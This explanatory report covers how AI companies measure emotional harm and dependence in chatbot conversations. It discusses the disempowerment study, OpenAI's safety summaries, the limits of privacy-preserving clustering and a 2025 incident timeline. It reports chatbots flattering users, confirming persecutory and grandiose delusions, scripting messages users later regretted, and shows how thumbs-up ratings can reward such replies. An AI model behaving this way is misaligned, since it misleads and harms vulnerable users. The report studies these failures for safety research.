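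Donated data don't always cover enough time. Nguyen and colleagues used a collection of Character.AI and Replika chats in which 63 people's files had usable dates. These histories spanned 92 days on average, but the median was 0.1 days (about two and a half hours) and two sessions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should look for recurring patterns across conversations before they intervene, but at least half of these histories are too short to contain one.

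The 19 people in the study of delusional chats by Moore and colleagues left much fuller records, some with tens of thousands of messages in hundreds of conversations over a few months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These results measure how long people stayed in a conversation, but studying dependence would also require data on whether they came back the next day. The results also don't establish causation, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to bring up romance.

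Surveys can also follow people after they stop using a chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants in an earlier experiment after a year, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that 108 of the 439 chatbot users it reached a second time had stopped using one. A company would see only that those accounts were inactive, not whether someone had recovered, lost interest or moved to a competitor. When people use several chatbots at once, each company also has only part of their history.

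### The privacy cost of linking

Linking a person's conversations makes dependence easier to detect and can reduce the effect of classifier errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of conversations at random, it will almost never flag 10 of one person's 40 by mistake. However, some errors repeat. A novelist who writes about lonely characters every night might get the same false label each time, and would look more dependent with each conversation.

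The drawback, as with OpenAI's linked labels, is an intimate record of each person. A label such as "increasingly lonely since March" is much easier to search, leak or misuse than the hundreds of pages of chat that companies already store.

Anthropic's privacy protections partly depend on not creating records that follow a person over time. In its 2026 appendix, the company explains that combining several studies is not an effective way to identify someone, because each study uses its own random sample and period. It says it would reconsider this assessment if it supported research that follows people over time. Using separate samples also prevents Anthropic's researchers from noticing when the same person returns every night.

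### Safety summaries

OpenAI already links some conversations to respond to people in danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry information about risk from one chat to the next. Suppose a user writes on Monday that life is pointless, and on Thursday asks a normally harmless question about medicine in a new chat. With a note from Monday's chat, ChatGPT can answer more carefully and suggest help.

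A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says they are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also reported gains of 16% and 50%, respectively, in long single conversations, where the model learned to use what the user had said earlier more effectively. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them.

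These results suggest that context from earlier chats helps, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, and it designed the test cases to be difficult. It also didn't report how often the system fails to write a needed note or writes one about somebody who is in no danger. The lower score for accuracy matters because a mistake in a note can affect several later conversations. If the system misread a novelist's draft as a confession, ChatGPT could treat the novelist as suicidal until the note expired.

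The notes were not designed to detect dependence and probably wouldn't. A user can come back every evening for a year without writing anything that counts as an acute risk, and a note that expires cannot record a year of use. OpenAI says it may try similar methods next in biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention emotional reliance.

### Linked data with aggregate results

Researchers can learn how common a pattern is without seeing any individual's history. An automated system could assign each person to one category based on their conversations, such as "seeks support on most days, and increasingly often", and release only the number of people in each category. Anthropic already gives outside researchers aggregate results without the conversations, but its studies treat each conversation separately.

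OpenAI is developing a system with a similar structure, but to detect misuse rather than study emotional use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests from business customers without letting staff read them. The customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem.

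A table of counts would also be much easier to protect with differential privacy than Urania's written descriptions. If each person belongs to exactly one category, adding or removing someone's entire history changes one count by one. With a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the usual method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. That would hardly matter for a group of 600, though it could hide a group of 20. The guarantee would cover each person's entire history, including those of heavy users, whom a guarantee for single conversations protects least.

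But it would apply only to the published table. The company would still have to create the linked labels internally, and users would have to trust it to delete them. Researchers would also need volunteers who let them compare the labels with interviews or questionnaires, because a regular evening habit can look the same in the logs whether it replaces a person's friendships or fills an hour before bed.

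## Harm and the potential for harm

Suppose a frightened man tells Claude he thinks his wife is having him followed. Claude replies that the grey car outside his office proves it. The reply strengthens his belief, and a month later he moves out and stops seeing his children.

This story involves a distressed user, a poor response, a risk created by the exchange, and real-world harm. The chat log records the man's fear and Claude's reply, and an analyst can infer the risk from them. The harm will appear in the log only if he comes back and describes it, and even then an analyst can't tell from the log whether he would have left anyway. Each step also doesn't always lead to the next, because Claude may give a frightened man a sensible answer, or he may ignore a bad one.

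OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning and counted undesired responses. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure the risk of harm itself, using about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic growth above wildlife they care about. Or they might submit a public comment that the chatbot drafted and that misstates their position.

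A transcript rarely reveals what someone deeply values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each problem:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments over to Claude.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values.

Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how the patient understands the illness, which creates a risk even if the doctor behaves perfectly. A high rating therefore doesn't show that harm occurred, and the advice may even have been good.

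Each kind of potential has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. The level depends mainly on how often the pattern occurs and how much is at stake, but also on how confident Claude sounds and whether the user questions it. The nurse who asked for a text cancelling dinner would probably get a "mild" for action distortion, because the rating instructions give a similar request as an example. Someone who asks what to do at every step of a job application would get a "moderate", and someone who cannot decide when to eat without asking Claude, a "severe".

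The study also rates four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely. They are vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance on Claude, and authority projection (treating Claude as a superior).

### Screening, rating and checking

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out purely technical work and conversations in which the user had malicious aims, since a chatbot shouldn't empower people to pursue such aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated them on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. It then summarised the relevant behaviour for clustering.

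The table gives the rates from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Scale | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
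| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master, parent or god | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

One conversation can count in several rows, so the rates cannot be added together. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, of 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. The vulnerability figure describes users' distress, not Claude's behavior. Even a passing wish to be dead counts as severe, however well Claude responds.

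The potential for distortion was most common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. Confusing "moderate" with "severe" counts as within one level, but such errors could change the severe rates a lot. Moderate action distortion potential is about 50 times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated only 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of about 1 in 5,650, slightly more than the entire severe rate in the table. The severe rate for reality distortion is less sensitive to such errors, since the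 model would have to misrate nearly a fifth of the moderate cases to produce it by mistake.

The row for authority projection shows that such errors occur. Severe cases are more than twice as common as moderate ones, which would be strange if the row measured a real attitude. One severe cluster included 15 to 20 cases in which a phrase like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in computer code or in Claude's replies. In other conversations the roles were reversed, and users demanded that Claude call them master.

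Screening probably matters less. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had shared as feedback, the small model discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale in the full ratings. If it misses the same proportion in ordinary traffic, correcting for this would raise the rates by roughly a seventh. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

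All four amplifying factors were associated with higher distortion potential, as expected. But the definitions overlap, so part of the association is true by definition. For example, a user who trusts Claude's judgment more than their own meets a criterion for severe value judgment distortion potential and one for authority projection.

### Persecution, scripts and regret

The clusters give a better idea of what the ratings refer to. The phrases in quotation marks are illustrations and not users' exact words.

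In one severe cluster, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and social media posts as evidence of a plot, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as proof and added to the story. Claude rarely questioned the story or suggested professional help. In a similar cluster, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings.

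In all the reality distortion clusters, Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and rarely made things up. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, so a typical case may be closer to "he's definitely in love with you" than to a belief about an elaborate plot. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations with the other two kinds of potential more often stayed at the same level, with the user returning for more verdicts or instructions.

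The main pattern in action distortion was Claude scripting messages for users to send. In the cluster about messages to romantic interests, Claude supplied the emojis and timing as well as the words, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation.

Sharma and colleagues call distortion "actualized" when the transcript contains evidence that it took effect. They found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of the sampled conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270), but found no cases for value judgments. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and often regretted it immediately. They felt that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their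 intuition. In another cluster of about the same size, users had accepted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

This is the study's closest evidence of injury, though "actualized" is a weaker term than it sounds. A user can qualify by saying that Claude has convinced them of something false, even if the belief has no consequences. The model also has to judge whether the belief is false, often from one person's account. Regret is ambiguous too, because a woman might regret sending a message that expressed exactly what she felt if the reply was cruel, but never regret sending words that weren't hers if they got her a date.

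Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or return to report it. That is plausible, but false alarms raise the rates, and the researchers had only a handful of real cases for testing these classifiers.

An experiment outside Anthropic shows why potential influence shouldn't be treated as actual influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

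One donation is a limited test of influence, which may take time to build. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an adviser gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, so checking single answers can miss the danger. Sharma and colleagues rate whole conversations, which improves on checking single answers, but they cannot track a person from one conversation to the next.

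### Why approval is a poor guide to welfare

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated 563,612 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% had a thumbs up, and the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

People usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Approval fell well below average when the transcript contained signs of actualized action distortion, often including regret. It stayed above average for actualized reality distortion, because someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it. The man who thinks his wife is having him followed might give Claude a thumbs up for being the only one to take him seriously. A company that trained its chatbot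 to maximise such ratings could end up rewarding the most harmful replies.

The finding doesn't prove that people prefer risky replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful ones. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the researchers found a consistent pattern across subjects. Timing may explain some of it, because approval of all conversations rose from about 76% to 84% during the period while risky conversations became more common. If two thirds of the risky conversations came from May 2025 or later, timing alone would put their approval about one percentage point above average.

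Companies don't normally train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often they were disempowering, so this model did not have the apparent bias of the thumbs data, but it did not correct the problem either.

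### The rise during 2025

In the same feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. Moderate vulnerability rose to about 4% of rated conversations. Actualized reality distortion reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the new models alone probably don't explain it. A change in the model's behaviour should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to use it or rate it. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people in general became steadily more vulnerable over the year.

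The trend could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are about code and 20 are risky. If better models make fewer coding mistakes and users rate only 250 conversations about code, the risky share rises from 2% to 2.7%, even though the number of risky conversations is still 20. Personal subjects did become a larger part of the feedback, but this shift cannot explain the whole trend, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

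Ordinary conversations would show trends better than feedback does, but Anthropic keeps them only for a limited time, which protects users' privacy. It could still track trends by rating a random sample every month and keeping only the totals. It could also have old and new models continue the same conversations, to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the users.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

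Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance measured poor responses instead of risk. Its classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The study found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations accounted for the most sycophantic cases, roughly 1,100 of the 3,400 in the sample, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

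Some users asked Claude to find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness, and it did. Others argued with its first answer. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, partly because the definition of sycophancy includes giving in to pushback. The additional pushback about relationships explains very little of the gap in sycophancy between subjects, since it would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point if pushback had the same effect everywhere.

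Anthropic trained two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on artificial conversations based on these patterns. For each conversation, the model in training wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Anthropic then tested the new models on real feedback conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved on guidance in general.

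The before-and-after comparison cannot show that the artificial conversations caused the improvement, because many other things change between generations of a model. Anthropic makes no causal claim. A stronger test would train two copies of the same model, one with these conversations and one without. The test cases also came from earlier models' failures, which favours a new model, as in OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations. Because Claude did the grading, a new model may have learned to avoid what the grader labels as flattery while still flattering people in subtler ways.

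Even a perfectly measured drop in sycophancy would not show that anyone's relationship went better. It also would not remove every risk described in the disempowerment study, because someone can still hand every decision to a chatbot that is always frank. Anthropic describes reducing sycophancy as necessary but not sufficient.

### Chosen deference and good advice

Anthropic notes that users in these conversations were active participants who asked for verdicts and scripts, "voluntarily ceding" their judgment. One could object that adults are entitled to do so. A woman with a chronic illness who finds decisions exhausting, for example, might let Claude plan her meals, her errands and her replies to relatives, and use the energy she saves to see friends. Her conversations could get high ratings for action distortion potential and reliance, although she may have more control over her life than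 before. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people who used chatbots every day, and the title of their paper, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, suggests that many users would say, as she might, that they had gained control.

Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself, and their framework treats it as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values. This distinction makes sense conceptually, but the count still doesn't show how many users were disempowered, because the ratings measure potential and a transcript seldom shows whether the user made an informed choice. Users can also be mistaken when they feel in control.

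A related dispute is about what a chatbot should do when someone asks it to take over. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating chatbots as fiduciaries, advisers with a duty to put the client's interests first. It concedes that a strict version could restrict users' freedom, but argues that a fiduciary should give guidance without acting as a moral authority. For the woman with the illness, that could mean planning her week as she asks and occasionally checking that the arrangement still suits her.

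Advice that turns out to be right is a harder case. A woman describes her partner's behaviour, and Claude says that he is abusive and she should leave. Under the instructions, such verdicts on third parties count towards value judgment distortion potential, even if he really is abusive. One defence is that Claude has heard only one side, so its confidence is unjustified even when it is correct. That is convincing if she has described a few evenings of sulking, but if she has described him strangling her, a balanced discussion of her values could be dangerous. The framework has no scale for the harm caused by withholding advice.

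Sharma and colleagues recognise the problem for acute crises, where they say immediate safety should come before empowerment. But under their rating instructions, specific steps in a crisis still count as action distortion if Claude repeatedly directs what the user does. A conversation in which Claude talks someone through getting to hospital could therefore add to the measured risk.

The ratings can also depend on small differences in wording. In one artificial example from the preference-model test, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both replies advise keeping it off, but one adds that the parent knows the child best, and the grader marked only the other as disempowering. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this grader was noisy and sometimes distinguished between replies with no apparent difference. This grader did not rate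 the 1.5 million conversations, but the instructions for those ratings also treat phrases such as "you should" as warning signs. Reminding people that a decision is theirs may well matter over hundreds of exchanges, but the study doesn't test this.

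## Patterns too rare or scattered to form a cluster

The disempowerment study found people who regretted sending messages Claude had written, and others who had ended relationships over beliefs Claude had confirmed. The researchers found them because they had described such harms in advance and searched for them. If Clio had only grouped the conversations by topic, these people might not have appeared in the results.

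Analysts see a cluster only if enough accounts and conversations share a pattern. A grave harm that affects few people can therefore be in the data without appearing in any cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

A harm can disappear in four ways:

- The sample contains too few cases.
- It contains enough cases, but they belong to many different topics.
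- The cases share a cluster, but its title doesn't mention the harm.
- A filter removes the cases before clustering begins.

A larger sample solves a shortage of cases but does much less about the other problems.

### An unpublished minimum

Anthropic says it sets a minimum cluster size because an unusual topic might point to one person, but it has not published the number. The Clio paper says only that there is a minimum for both accounts and conversations, and neither Anthropic's appendix on affective use nor its 2026 appendix on outside research gives a figure.

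In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues report 132 clusters from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, an average of about 55 conversations per cluster. At least one cluster must have been no larger than the average, so the study's minimum cluster size was at most about 55. It may have been much lower, and other studies may use a different minimum.

Some researchers publish their minimum cluster sizes. Mehta removed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and then measured coherence, which is roughly how well the conversations in a cluster belong together. The average score was 0.662, compared with 0.653 without the privacy protections. A company that checked only the quality of its remaining clusters would not notice which conversations it had lost.

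*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Its method sorts 2,000 records into ten clusters, adds random noise to the size of each, and releases no keywords or summary for any cluster whose noisy size is below 50. A pattern in fewer than about 2.5% of the records would therefore usually stay hidden, even if the clustering separated it perfectly.

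Anthropic's minimum also applies to overlaps between clusters. An analyst might find a large cluster about loneliness and want to know how many of those conversations also belong to a cluster about giving up work. If the overlap is below the minimum, the analyst can't see the count, even though both clusters are visible.

### Forty-five cases in 4.46 million conversations

Suppose that in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a user becomes convinced they have made a world-changing discovery that only Claude understands. Anthropic's 2025 sample of 4.46 million conversations would contain about 45 cases. A sample of 250,000, the size each outside research group had in 2026, would contain two or three.

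Companies can afford larger samples. At Clio's 2024 price of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, analysing all 4.46 million would cost about $2,200, and ten times as many would cost about $22,000. But even 450 cases might not form a cluster if the conversations seem to be about different things.

Suppose 20 of the 45 users talk about physics, 15 about religion and 10 about business. The physics conversations might concern gravity, free energy or the nature of time, and Clio would put these topics in separate clusters. If clusters average 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assumed when they estimated costs, the sample would produce about 44,600 clusters. A cluster about theories of gravity might contain three of the 45 cases and 97 ordinary conversations with students and hobbyists.

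Analysts would have little reason to examine that cluster closely. The model that names it is given 50 summaries, which would probably include one or two of the three cases, and the name has to fit most of the 50. Three odd conversations in 100 would also match Clio's normal error rate of about 3%.

Clio's concern scores might not help either. If the three cases scored 5, the maximum, and the other 97 scored 1, the cluster's average would be 1.12. Tamkin and colleagues omitted clusters averaging below 1.75 from their chart comparing concern scores with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, to make the chart easier to read. For the cluster to appear there, at least 19 of the 100 conversations would have to score 5 if the rest scored 1.

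Scattering can hide much more common patterns too. A pattern in 1 of every 1,000 conversations would produce about 4,460 cases in the sample, or one for every ten clusters if spread evenly. Real harms are unlikely to spread so evenly, since grand discoveries probably come up more often in talk about physics than about recipes. But the example shows why a missing cluster is weak evidence of how common a pattern is. If the minimum cluster size were 50, the absence of a cluster would suggest a rate below about 1 in 89,000 only if all the cases grouped together. It would suggest no particular limit if they could scatter.

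### Accurate but bland titles

Even if all 45 cases landed in one cluster, they might share it with 55 ordinary conversations about spirituality. "Explore spiritual experiences and personal meaning" would then be an accurate title, but readers couldn't tell from it that almost half of the users were losing touch with reality.

Tamkin and colleagues list overly broad labels among Clio's weaknesses. When they manually checked clusters built from flagged conversations, the inaccurate titles most often erred by describing the type of harm too generically. The reviewers judged whether a title fitted the cluster's contents, so a title that was true but vague could pass.

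Merging small clusters makes this worse because one description then has to cover unrelated activities. A group of 20 people who all believe Claude is a trapped spirit could end up in a cluster titled "Discuss consciousness and folklore".

Bland titles are more of a risk when researchers ask about topics than when they ask about problems. Asking about problems tends to produce descriptions that overstate harm.

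### What the affective-use study left out

Filters can remove evidence of harm before clustering begins. For its 2025 study of affective use, Anthropic clustered users' worries separately from their topics, first using a classifier to check whether the user had expressed any personal difficulties, concerns or challenges. A man who is overjoyed because he thinks he has overturned physics may express none, so his conversation would probably be missing from the clusters of worries. If it did appear, it would most likely be in a cluster about colleagues who won't listen.

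Anthropic also left out several subjects and groups by design:

- Delusions and conspiracy theories, which it called a critical area for separate study. A chatbot that agrees with a false belief every night can make it harder for the user to doubt it, and people may give up jobs or marriages because of such beliefs.
- Extreme usage. Anthropic hoped that later studies would help it understand what "extreme" emotional use looks like. People who use a chatbot for many hours a day have the most opportunity to become dependent on it, and the least time for anyone else.
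- Roleplay, apart from how common it was. Anthropic considered the data too sparse for rigorous analysis, although 0.1% of the sample, its upper limit for romantic and sexual roleplay, would still be about 4,460 conversations.
- Minors, because Claude.ai is for adults. Axios noted that chatbots' tendency to reinforce delusions or encourage self-harm is especially problematic for young people.
- Voice conversations. OpenAI found emotional subjects more common in voice than in text, so a study of text alone probably misses some of the most intimate use.
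- Products built for companionship. Their users come for a relationship, and the chatbots may encourage attachment that Anthropic trains Claude to discourage.

Roleplay matters because people don't always consider it pretence. Sharma and colleagues found that in one of the clusters about attachment, Claude played the user's boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse, with a name and anniversary dates. In more than half of these cases, users said the relationship was real. Some kept files of shared memories so that the same partner could return in a new conversation. Losing that partner could cause real grief, which a study that excluded roleplay would miss.

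Anthropic disclosed these exclusions and aimed to describe typical use, so they don't make the study misleading. The disempowerment study later covered delusions, but it also used only Claude.ai conversations, so it adds little about teenagers and nothing about companion apps.

Companies can also remove clusters after the analysis. Before sharing results with the three outside groups in 2026, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, which contained about 3% to 4% of the conversations. It gave the researchers a reason each time. One reason was that a description revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. A cluster about coaxing Claude into a sexual relationship could be redacted or removed for this reason.

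### Filtering before clustering

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by running a sensitive classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude flag conversations related to politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and ran Clio on those. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as one about explaining the political system. In response to others, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit.

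The same approach would help with the 45 imagined discoverers. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and 99.9% specificity for this pattern. It would flag about 40 of the 45 cases and 4,460 other conversations. The cases would rise from 0.001% of the data to almost 1%. If Clio then grouped the flagged conversations by what the user believed about the discovery, and not by its subject, the 40 cases could fill most of a cluster. (Whether analysts saw it would still depend on the minimum, since 40 conversations would pass Mehta's limit of 25 but not a limit of 50.)

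False alarms matter less here than when a company estimates prevalence, because clustering can separate them from the real cases. For example, a novelist's drafts about a mad physicist might form their own cluster. The company can therefore use a loose filter that catches nearly everything relevant, then use Clio to sort the results.

Sharma and colleagues provide good evidence that this works for scattered harms. One cluster of about 50 cases grouped users who had come to believe that dead people were stalking them, that the police were watching them, that a company was abusing a conscious AI, or that someone was secretly in love with them. A topic search would probably have split these conversations among crime, technology and relationships. They made up about 1 in 30,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the sample, so filtering revealed a pattern only about three times as common as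 the imagined one.

But the researchers already knew they were looking for distorted beliefs. They chose factors such as attachment and vulnerability partly because these had stood out in earlier conversations. Their test of the first filter also relied on their definitions of moderate and severe cases, so it can't show how many conversations the filter would keep for a harm nobody had defined.

A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask Claude every night whether a switched-off cooker could start a fire. Each answer could be kind and accurate, yet relieve her for only an hour and leave her less able to go to bed without asking. A filter for delusions would miss the conversation, and one for emotional support might classify it as a question about kitchen appliances. A company can write a classifier for the problem once a clinician has described it, but until then filtering is likely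 to discard the evidence.

Filters sometimes make informative mistakes. For example, a classifier for the opposite relationship flagged users who made Claude call them master. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a classifier error, though they suggest the behaviour could reinforce an inflated sense of authority. The classifier caught this behaviour because it closely resembled the one they had defined, but the case of the woman with the cooker might not resemble anything on their list.

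A company has a better chance of finding harms it didn't expect if it filters conversations by situation instead of by harm. After Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on conversations in which Claude did so, without deciding beforehand what might go wrong. For emotional use, a company could select all conversations that mention a recent death, or all those with more than 200 messages. Either filter would still miss a retired man who mentions, in a short chat about railway software, that he no longer phones his son.

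### Other ways to find hidden cases

Researchers can also ask a broad question about how people interact with Claude rather than what they talk about. For example, they can ask whether the user's attitude to Claude or to other people changed during the conversation. This would bring the physics, religion and business cases closer together even if no one had thought to look for delusions.

The disempowerment study clustered descriptions of behaviour in this way, but only after filtering, so it doesn't show how well such questions work on unfiltered conversations. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the cluster summaries were sometimes unfaithful to the transcripts, so an analyst would need some way to check that a surprising pattern was real.

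Comparing two independent labels is a good way to find what one of them misses. Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers examined the clusters where they disagreed. In one cluster, about unconstrained fictional roleplay on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations. However, this method relies on cluster averages, and three serious cases in a cluster of 100 conversations would barely change them.

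A search for outliers could find conversations unlike any others. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, however badly it fits, and Tamkin and colleagues say rare topics are among those it groups poorly. A company could list the summaries farthest from any cluster's centre and have a model check them for harm. That might find someone with a unique delusion about a garden gate. But a conversation summarised only as a request for help with a theory of gravity will look typical, whatever state the user is in. Many outliers would be odd but harmless, and describing one to an analyst could expose the person who wrote it. Tamkin and colleagues report no test of outlier search for emotional harm.

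The remaining option is to let a few authorised people see groups that are too small to show ordinary analysts. Anthropic already does this in safety runs, which have no minimum cluster size. In one case, staff used Clio to find heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Requiring each cluster to include many accounts could have hidden them.

For emotional harm, the reviewers could be clinicians who read only the descriptions of small clusters, and the company could publish what they learned without describing the people involved. This remedy has the best chance of finding a harm nobody expected, provided the cases group together. It is also the most intrusive, because the people in those clusters may be in distress and have broken no rules. A company would need to tell users about such reviews, limit who could take part and keep the results from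 staff who enforce its rules.

Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums would protect users better but hide more small groups. With a minimum of 100, Anthropic would have had to drop the disempowerment study's clusters about regretted messages and false beliefs, or merge them into others.

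## How emotional harms came to light in 2025

The public first learned about severe emotional harm from chatbots mainly through the people affected, their relatives, and the reporters and lawyers they contacted. Companies published most of their own analyses later. The table lists the main events of 2025, with an earlier lawsuit and some later ones for comparison.

| Date | Channel | Event |
|---|---|---|
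| October 2024 | Lawsuit | A family blames the companion app Character.AI for the suicide of a 14-year-old |
| March 2025 | Users' emails | OpenAI's leaders hear from people having revelatory conversations with ChatGPT |
| March 2025 | Company research | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab report on heavy users |
| Late April 2025 | Testers and user complaints | OpenAI releases a flattering version of GPT-4o and withdraws it within days |
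| June 2025 | Press | The New York Times describes users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged |
| August 2025 | Relatives, press and a lawsuit | Reports of two suicides and a murder-suicide; the Raine family sues OpenAI |
| 16 September 2025 | Congress | Bereaved parents testify |
| 27 October 2025 | Company analysis | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of crisis |
| November 2025 | Lawsuits and press | Seven more suits; the Times reconstructs what OpenAI knew |
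| June and October 2026 | State attorneys general | Nine states sue OpenAI |

### Emails, news stories and clinicians

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct these events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

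Emails like these can't show how common an experience is, but OpenAI could have based a classifier on them. At the time, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI and MIT published their findings about heavy users in the same month. In response to the findings, the safety researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

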